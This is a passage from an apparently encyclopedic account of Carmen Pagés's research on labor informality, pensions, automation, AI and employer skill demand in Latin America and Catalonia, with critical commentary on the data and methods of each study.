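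Low productivity can also cause informality directly. A woman who earns a few dollars a day selling fruit can't afford a 30% contribution, and registering her stall would not make it more productive. Reducing payroll contributions may change little for people like her. It should matter more for firms that could afford to operate formally but find it cheaper not to. Determining how many firms are in each position requires evidence beyond the large productivity gaps between small and large firms.

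As division chief, Pagés returned to the problem with Mariano Bosch and Ángel Melguizo in the Inter-American Development Bank's *Better Pensions, Better Jobs* (2013). They asked why only a minority of workers save for retirement through payroll contributions more than half a century after governments created the systems. Ugwumadu (2013), in *Call for pension reform in Latin America and Caribbean*, reported the bank's warning that up to 140 million people would reach retirement age by 2050, and that about 83 million of them would not have contributed enough for a pension. That is 59%, nearly the same as the share of people who were not saving in 2013, so the bank was in effect predicting that coverage would not improve without reform.

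According to the World Bank's jobs and development blog, the book called for a universal non-contributory pension and labor market reforms to promote formal jobs. A non-contributory pension is funded from the government's general budget, so people qualify without paying into it. Making it universal matters for employment because workers keep it when they take a formal job. In the example, free insurance for everyone would reduce the gain from informality from 13 back to 5. The remaining 5 comes from payroll contributions, so a universal pension would not be enough without other reforms.

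Pagés and Heckman's 2004 comparison of countries gives the proposal some support, because payroll contributions were the only labor cost they consistently associated with lower employment. But they studied total employment, not the division between formal and informal jobs. A guaranteed pension could also weaken the incentive to contribute, because workers who are sure of a basic income in old age have less need to save.

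Finding reliable revenue for a universal pension would be another problem. Latin American governments collected taxes worth about 17% of national output in 2005, compared with 36% in developed countries. Many firms already avoid tax, and higher taxes on those that pay could push some of them into informality too.

In *Jobs for Growth* (2015), Pagés and her IDB colleagues Verónica Alaimo, Mariano Bosch, David Kaplan and Laura Ripani extended the argument beyond pensions to other labor policies, including job placement, training and support for the unemployed.

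## Automation, artificial intelligence and the demand for skills

Pagés began writing about automation in her last years at the IDB. In 2017 she and Laura Ripani published an article on employment in the "fourth industrial revolution", a popular name for the spread of AI, robotics and related technologies. It appeared in *Robot-lución*, an issue of the Integration and Trade Journal on automation and regional integration. She then helped coordinate *The Future of Work* (2018), a joint report by the African, Asian and Inter-American development banks and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, and wrote its opening chapter with Nikola Milushev. In Barcelona she has concentrated on which skills employers ask for, a narrower question that can be answered more directly with data.

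### An opportunity for the region?

In *El futuro del trabajo en América Latina y el Caribe*, Bosch, Pagés and Ripani (2018) argued that a "technological tsunami" and an aging population would reshape work in the region. They saw both as opportunities if governments, firms and workers prepared for them.

Much of the paper responds to alarming forecasts. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation within 10 to 20 years. The same method gave 62% for the Dominican Republic and 75% for Guatemala. Bosch and colleagues thought these numbers were too high because the method assumes that machines take over whole occupations. Most jobs combine many tasks, and machines can do only some of them. Other researchers who made the estimate task by task put the US figure at 9%.

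The paper's example is the bank teller. Cash machines took over handing out money, but tellers still arranged loans and sorted out payments. According to the paper, the number of tellers in the United States grew from under 10,000 in 1971 to over 400,000 in 2010. The first figure can't be right, because the country had more than 13,000 commercial banks in 1971. Both figures may be for cash machines instead.

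The 9% figure is also less reassuring than it looks because it leaves out jobs that machines could partly do. Milushev and Pagés reported that existing technology could fully automate only 5% to 10% of jobs, but could take over at least 30% of the activities in another 60% of occupations. If software does 30% of ten clerks' work, seven clerks can do the rest, and the office will keep all ten only if it finds more work for them. These estimates are based on the technology of the mid-2010s, before language models could write software or draft contracts.

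Bosch and colleagues added that replacing a worker has to be profitable, not just technically possible. Where wages are low, a robot may cost more than the person it would replace. Small firms, scarce skills and poor internet access slow adoption further. In a survey of Peruvian firms, only 27% had adopted new technologies, or 7% excluding advanced network services. Slow adoption protects some jobs but helps keep the region's productivity low. According to the foreword to the four banks' report, the biggest risk for many countries is missing out on the new technology.

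The case for optimism about the total number of jobs was mostly historical. Farming and manufacturing lost most of their share of US employment, but jobs elsewhere replaced those lost, and new tasks and occupations accounted for half of US job growth between 1980 and 2010. Milushev and Pagés explained why this might not happen again. In the past, higher productivity raised incomes and spending, and firms hired workers to meet the demand. If machines can meet the additional demand too, higher incomes will create fewer jobs. Bosch and colleagues acknowledged that the few studies of robots' observed effects found lower employment, lower wages or both, and that there was hardly any evidence from Latin America.

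Aging is easier to predict. In several European countries, the share of people aged 65 and over took 50 to 75 years to rise from 10% to 20%. Bosch and colleagues expected the same change to take 22 years in Mexico and 20 in Nicaragua. Pension systems would then have more people to support and fewer workers paying in. Platforms such as Uber could make this worse because, as in informal employment, the people who work through them often have no employer to pay social security contributions.

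The paper recommends that governments adapt labor law and social protection to new kinds of work, use technology to improve public services, and reduce the costs of change for workers and firms. It recommends that firms train people as well as hire them, offer apprenticeships, and overcome their bias against workers over 50. It advises individuals to keep learning and to expect to work longer than their parents did, perhaps part-time.

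Few people would object to any of this, partly because the paper doesn't specify which labor rules to change or who should pay for the training. Continuous learning is also hard for a street vendor who loses a day's income by attending a course. The Inter-American Development Bank's blog summary of the four banks' report was more specific about money, mentioning taxes on robots and a universal basic income as possible policies.

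### Occupations and skills on LinkedIn

*What are the most in-demand occupations and emerging skills in the region?* (Amaral, Azuara et al., 2019) combined household surveys with LinkedIn profiles to examine which jobs and skills were already growing. Pagés wrote it with six colleagues from her division.

The surveys covered urban workers aged 25 to 54 in nine countries. Between 2000 and 2015, cleaners and financial specialists gained the most in share of employment, while managers and machine operators lost the most. In richer countries, computers and robots had eliminated many middle-wage jobs, and employment had grown in high-wage and low-wage ones. Latin America showed a weaker version of this pattern in employment but not in wages, which rose more slowly in knowledge occupations than in manual ones.

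Amaral and colleagues linked the changes to technology, but their results only partly fit that explanation. The share of machine operators, who do routine work, fell as expected. But the share of managers, whose work is hard to automate, fell the most, and salespeople, whose work the study classifies as easy to automate, were among the fastest-growing groups.

The supply of educated workers had also grown faster than the number of professional jobs, so more graduates were doing manual work. The paper could not establish whether the region's firms had little use for advanced skills or whether a shortage of good skills had stopped the industries that need them from growing. The distinction matters for policy because more university places would help if skills were short, but might only produce more overqualified manual workers if firms had little use for them.

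To measure demand for skills, the team used LinkedIn profiles from Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Mexico. They identified the skills people listed in each occupation, then looked at which occupations were gaining or losing new hires between 2015 and 2017. If hiring shifts from accountants to web developers, measured demand for web development rises and demand for accounting falls. The measure mostly misses changes within an occupation, such as accountants starting to need to write code.

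Half of the 20 fastest-growing skills, including AI, were directly tied to digital technology. Leadership, negotiation and people management declined because there were fewer new jobs for managers. Employers may still have valued such skills. LinkedIn users tend to list technical abilities, and the authors cited employer surveys in the region that ranked social skills and critical thinking highly. LinkedIn's membership equaled about 20% of the region's labor force and was more educated than average, so the data contain little about farm laborers or domestic workers.

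The team also built a prototype "labor market GPS" to help people leave declining occupations. It compares the skills used in each occupation, lists the closest matches and shows what a worker would need to learn. For an administrative employee in Argentina, the closest match was customer service specialist. In Chile it was accounts receivable clerk, with no additional skills required. But the third-closest match in Chile was social worker, a profession that normally requires its own degree. Similar skills are a useful starting point for career advice, but they don't guarantee that someone can get the job.

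Amaral, Eng and colleagues, again including Pagés, had developed the method for ten of the G20 countries in *How Far Can Your Skills Take You* (2018). The paper recommends using LinkedIn data alongside traditional sources, which is sensible given who is missing from the site.

*Automation in Latin America* (Bustelo, Egaña del Sol and colleagues, 2020), one of the division's better-known studies of automation, estimated that 21% of women and 19% of men were at high risk of automation, meaning a probability above 70%. Pagés did not write the study, but she interviewed Pablo Egaña about its method for the Inter-American Development Bank podcast *How Does the Digital Revolution Affect Women*.

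### Robots and AI in Catalan job advertisements

At UOC, Pagés and her colleagues turned from studying workers' profiles to studying employers' job advertisements. Christmann, Muñoz Martínez, Àngels Fitó and Pagés wrote *Robòtica, intel·ligència artificial i mercat de treball a Catalunya* soon after ChatGPT brought generative AI to the public.

They distinguished three effects of automation on employment. Machines can take over tasks, which helps workers if the tasks are secondary to their jobs and threatens those jobs if the tasks are central. Automation can also make a firm more productive, so that it cuts prices, sells more and perhaps hires more. If customers already buy as much as they want, though, lower prices won't create enough sales to save the jobs. Finally, new technology can create new tasks and occupations. Since these effects work in different directions, theory can't determine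 whether employment will rise or fall.

Studying only the firms that install robots would overstate the benefit to employment, because these firms often hire more people while their competitors lose business and cut jobs. For AI, Christmann and colleagues cited US research in which firms that advertised for AI skills later hired fewer people, both for other work and overall. That research found no effect on whole industries or occupations, possibly because AI was still too rare.

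They also warned against treating exposure as job loss. Exposure is the degree to which a technology could perform or assist with a job's tasks. A lawyer whose software drafts contracts is highly exposed, but might gain clients or lose the job. A Goldman Sachs report had recently attracted headlines about 300 million affected jobs, and the Catalan team pointed out that many of those workers might work with AI instead of losing their jobs to it.

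To find out where firms were adopting the technologies, the team used job advertisements from April 2020 to April 2022. The data came from Lightcast, a company that collects advertisements from online portals and uses algorithms to classify them by occupation, industry and required skills. The team counted an advertisement if it mentioned any of 12 skills, such as robotics, machine learning or TensorFlow, a software library for building AI models.

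| | Catalonia | Madrid region |
|---|---|---|
| Online advertisements | 662,000 | 551,000 |
| Share asking for robotics skills | 1.23% | 0.48% |
| Share asking for AI skills | 0.23% | 0.46% |
| Share of Spain's robotics advertisements | 30% | 10% |
| Share of Spain's AI advertisements | 26% | 44% |

In Catalonia, about 8,100 job advertisements asked for robotics skills and 1,500 for AI skills. Demand for robotics skills was concentrated in manufacturing and in jobs installing and maintaining machines. About one in six advertisements for electrical engineers mentioned robotics. Demand for AI skills was concentrated in technology services, but even among systems analysts, the occupation with the highest share, only about 1% of advertisements asked for them.

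The more detailed results are fragile because there were so few AI advertisements. Among makers of metal products, 1.18% of job advertisements were for AI jobs, the highest share of any Catalan industry and far above that of computer programming. But these manufacturers weren't among the ten industries with the most AI advertisements, so their share must represent fewer than about 50 advertisements, which a few companies could have placed.

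These AI figures are dated, since the period ended before ChatGPT's release. They also measure something narrower than the use of AI, because most of the AI skills on the list are for building or adapting AI systems. A law firm that buys an AI service has no reason to advertise for a TensorFlow expert, and a company may train its existing staff or hire a consultancy instead. Generative AI makes this problem worse because people can use it without programming. AI could therefore be widely used even if few job advertisements ask for AI skills.

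Christmann and colleagues expected AI to raise demand for technology workers at first and later to take over some of their tasks. More recent data from another region are consistent with the expected initial rise in demand. The Inter-American Development Bank analyzed 6.2 million online vacancies in 15 Latin American countries from 2022 to 2025 and found that AI-related vacancies increased rapidly in 2025, even though job postings in general slowed.

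That increase can't be used to test the second part of the forecast, which concerns programmers and analysts generally, not only AI specialists. A better test would compare hiring of beginners and experienced staff in the same occupations, because beginners often do the simpler work that AI can take over most easily. The UOC team could attempt this because Lightcast's data include the experience that employers require. They would still have to separate the effects of AI from those of an ordinary slowdown, when firms also tend to cut junior hiring.

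### How widely employers want soft skills

Soft skills are the abilities to manage oneself, deal with others and reason. Some researchers expect automation to make these skills more valuable, and many education agencies assume that they are useful in almost every job. Miriam Durán and Pagés tested that assumption in Oikonomics' *Jornada laboral, productividad e inteligencia artificial* (2024), using 1.7 million Catalan job advertisements from July 2018 to June 2023.

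Among job advertisements that listed any skills, 72.3% listed at least one soft skill, compared with 53.3% for digital skills and 3.1% for environmental ones. In the last year of the data, the share listing a soft skill was 79.5%. The soft skills employers wanted varied by occupation.

Durán and Pagés counted a skill as relevant to an occupation if at least 10% of job advertisements for that occupation asked for it. Only two skills were relevant in more than half of occupations: adapting to change (67.5%) and taking responsibility (56.2%). Teamwork, problem-solving and time management were each relevant in between a quarter and half of occupations.

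These results depend heavily on the 10% threshold. A skill that appeared in 9% of the advertisements for every occupation would score zero, while one that appeared in 11% would score 100%. Without a threshold, a few unusual advertisements would make every skill look universal, but it would be useful to know how the ranking changes at 5% or 20%. The measure also gives an occupation with a few hundred vacancies the same weight as one with tens of thousands.

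Skills looked more general when compared across industries. Adapting to change was relevant in 95.2% of industries, and six soft skills were relevant in more than half. This is unsurprising, because one industry employs people in many occupations. For example, a hospital needs managers who can lead, even if most of its staff don't have to.

Durán and Pagés concluded that colleges should teach a few soft skills to everyone and choose the others according to the occupation. The advice is reasonable, but the evidence is weaker than the size of the dataset suggests. Job advertisements may omit skills that employers take for granted. An advertisement for a nurse might list a nursing degree and night shifts but not teamwork, even though hospitals expect it. Durán and Pagés acknowledged that such omissions could lead them to underestimate demand. The omissions could also make a general skill look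 specific to certain occupations, if employers mention it only where applicants might not expect it.

### The university's tools and their blind spots

On May 29, 2026, Pagés described her unit's work at Cedefop, the European Union's agency for vocational training, in Thessaloniki. In *A Skills Intelligence Ecosystem*, Pagés (2026) says the unit had processed nearly 10 million job postings from 2018 to 2025. Universities have traditionally learned what employers want by consulting a few companies, which she considers too small a sample. Career counselors often lack current information, and the university has almost 100,000 students to advise.

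Its labor market reports for teachers now feed into decisions about proposing, designing and reviewing degrees. The university also has more than 99 short courses in soft, digital and environmental skills. Professional GPS develops the idea that Pagés and her IDB colleagues had tried out with LinkedIn data.

The unit uses AI to produce this information. Language models extract occupations from long educational and technical texts, where the same job can have many names. Another model turns each name into a list of numbers, so that names with similar meanings get similar numbers, and software matches it to the closest occupation in ESCO, the European Union's official classification. AI also translates the names of skills from English into Catalan. People review the results.

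Pagés, whose team already relies on AI, was cautious about going further. She said that AI alone could not close the gap between vacancies, which describe what employers need, and course descriptions, which set out what students will learn. Human judgment, she said, remains essential "for now, and likely structurally". She also warned that the unit can lose the trust of the people who use its data after one visible error.

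She also acknowledged that the advertisements underrepresent small firms, construction and low-skilled occupations, and that a change in the websites Lightcast covers can look like a change in the labor market. The ESCO skills classification allows comparisons between countries but is slow to add new skills. Lightcast's list changes faster, but using it makes the unit depend on a commercial supplier.

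The weak coverage of small firms is a serious problem in Catalonia, where small and medium-sized companies employ 70% of the workforce. In *Imbalance and Talent Shortage in the Catalan Labor Market*, López, Pagés and Pedro-Aznar compared online job advertisements with a telephone and online survey that PIMEC, the unit's partner in the Catalan skills barometer, carried out between March and October 2024. They found that the advertisements often understated what these firms needed. The advertisements came from 2022 and 2023, so some of the difference could reflect changes in demand. But small firms often hire through acquaintances, and collecting more postings won't capture vacancies that nobody advertises online.

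Pagés now wants to combine vacancy data with surveys, interviews and records of what graduates go on to do. Graduate records would be especially valuable because job advertisements can show which skills employers ask for, but not whether learning them helps people get jobs.
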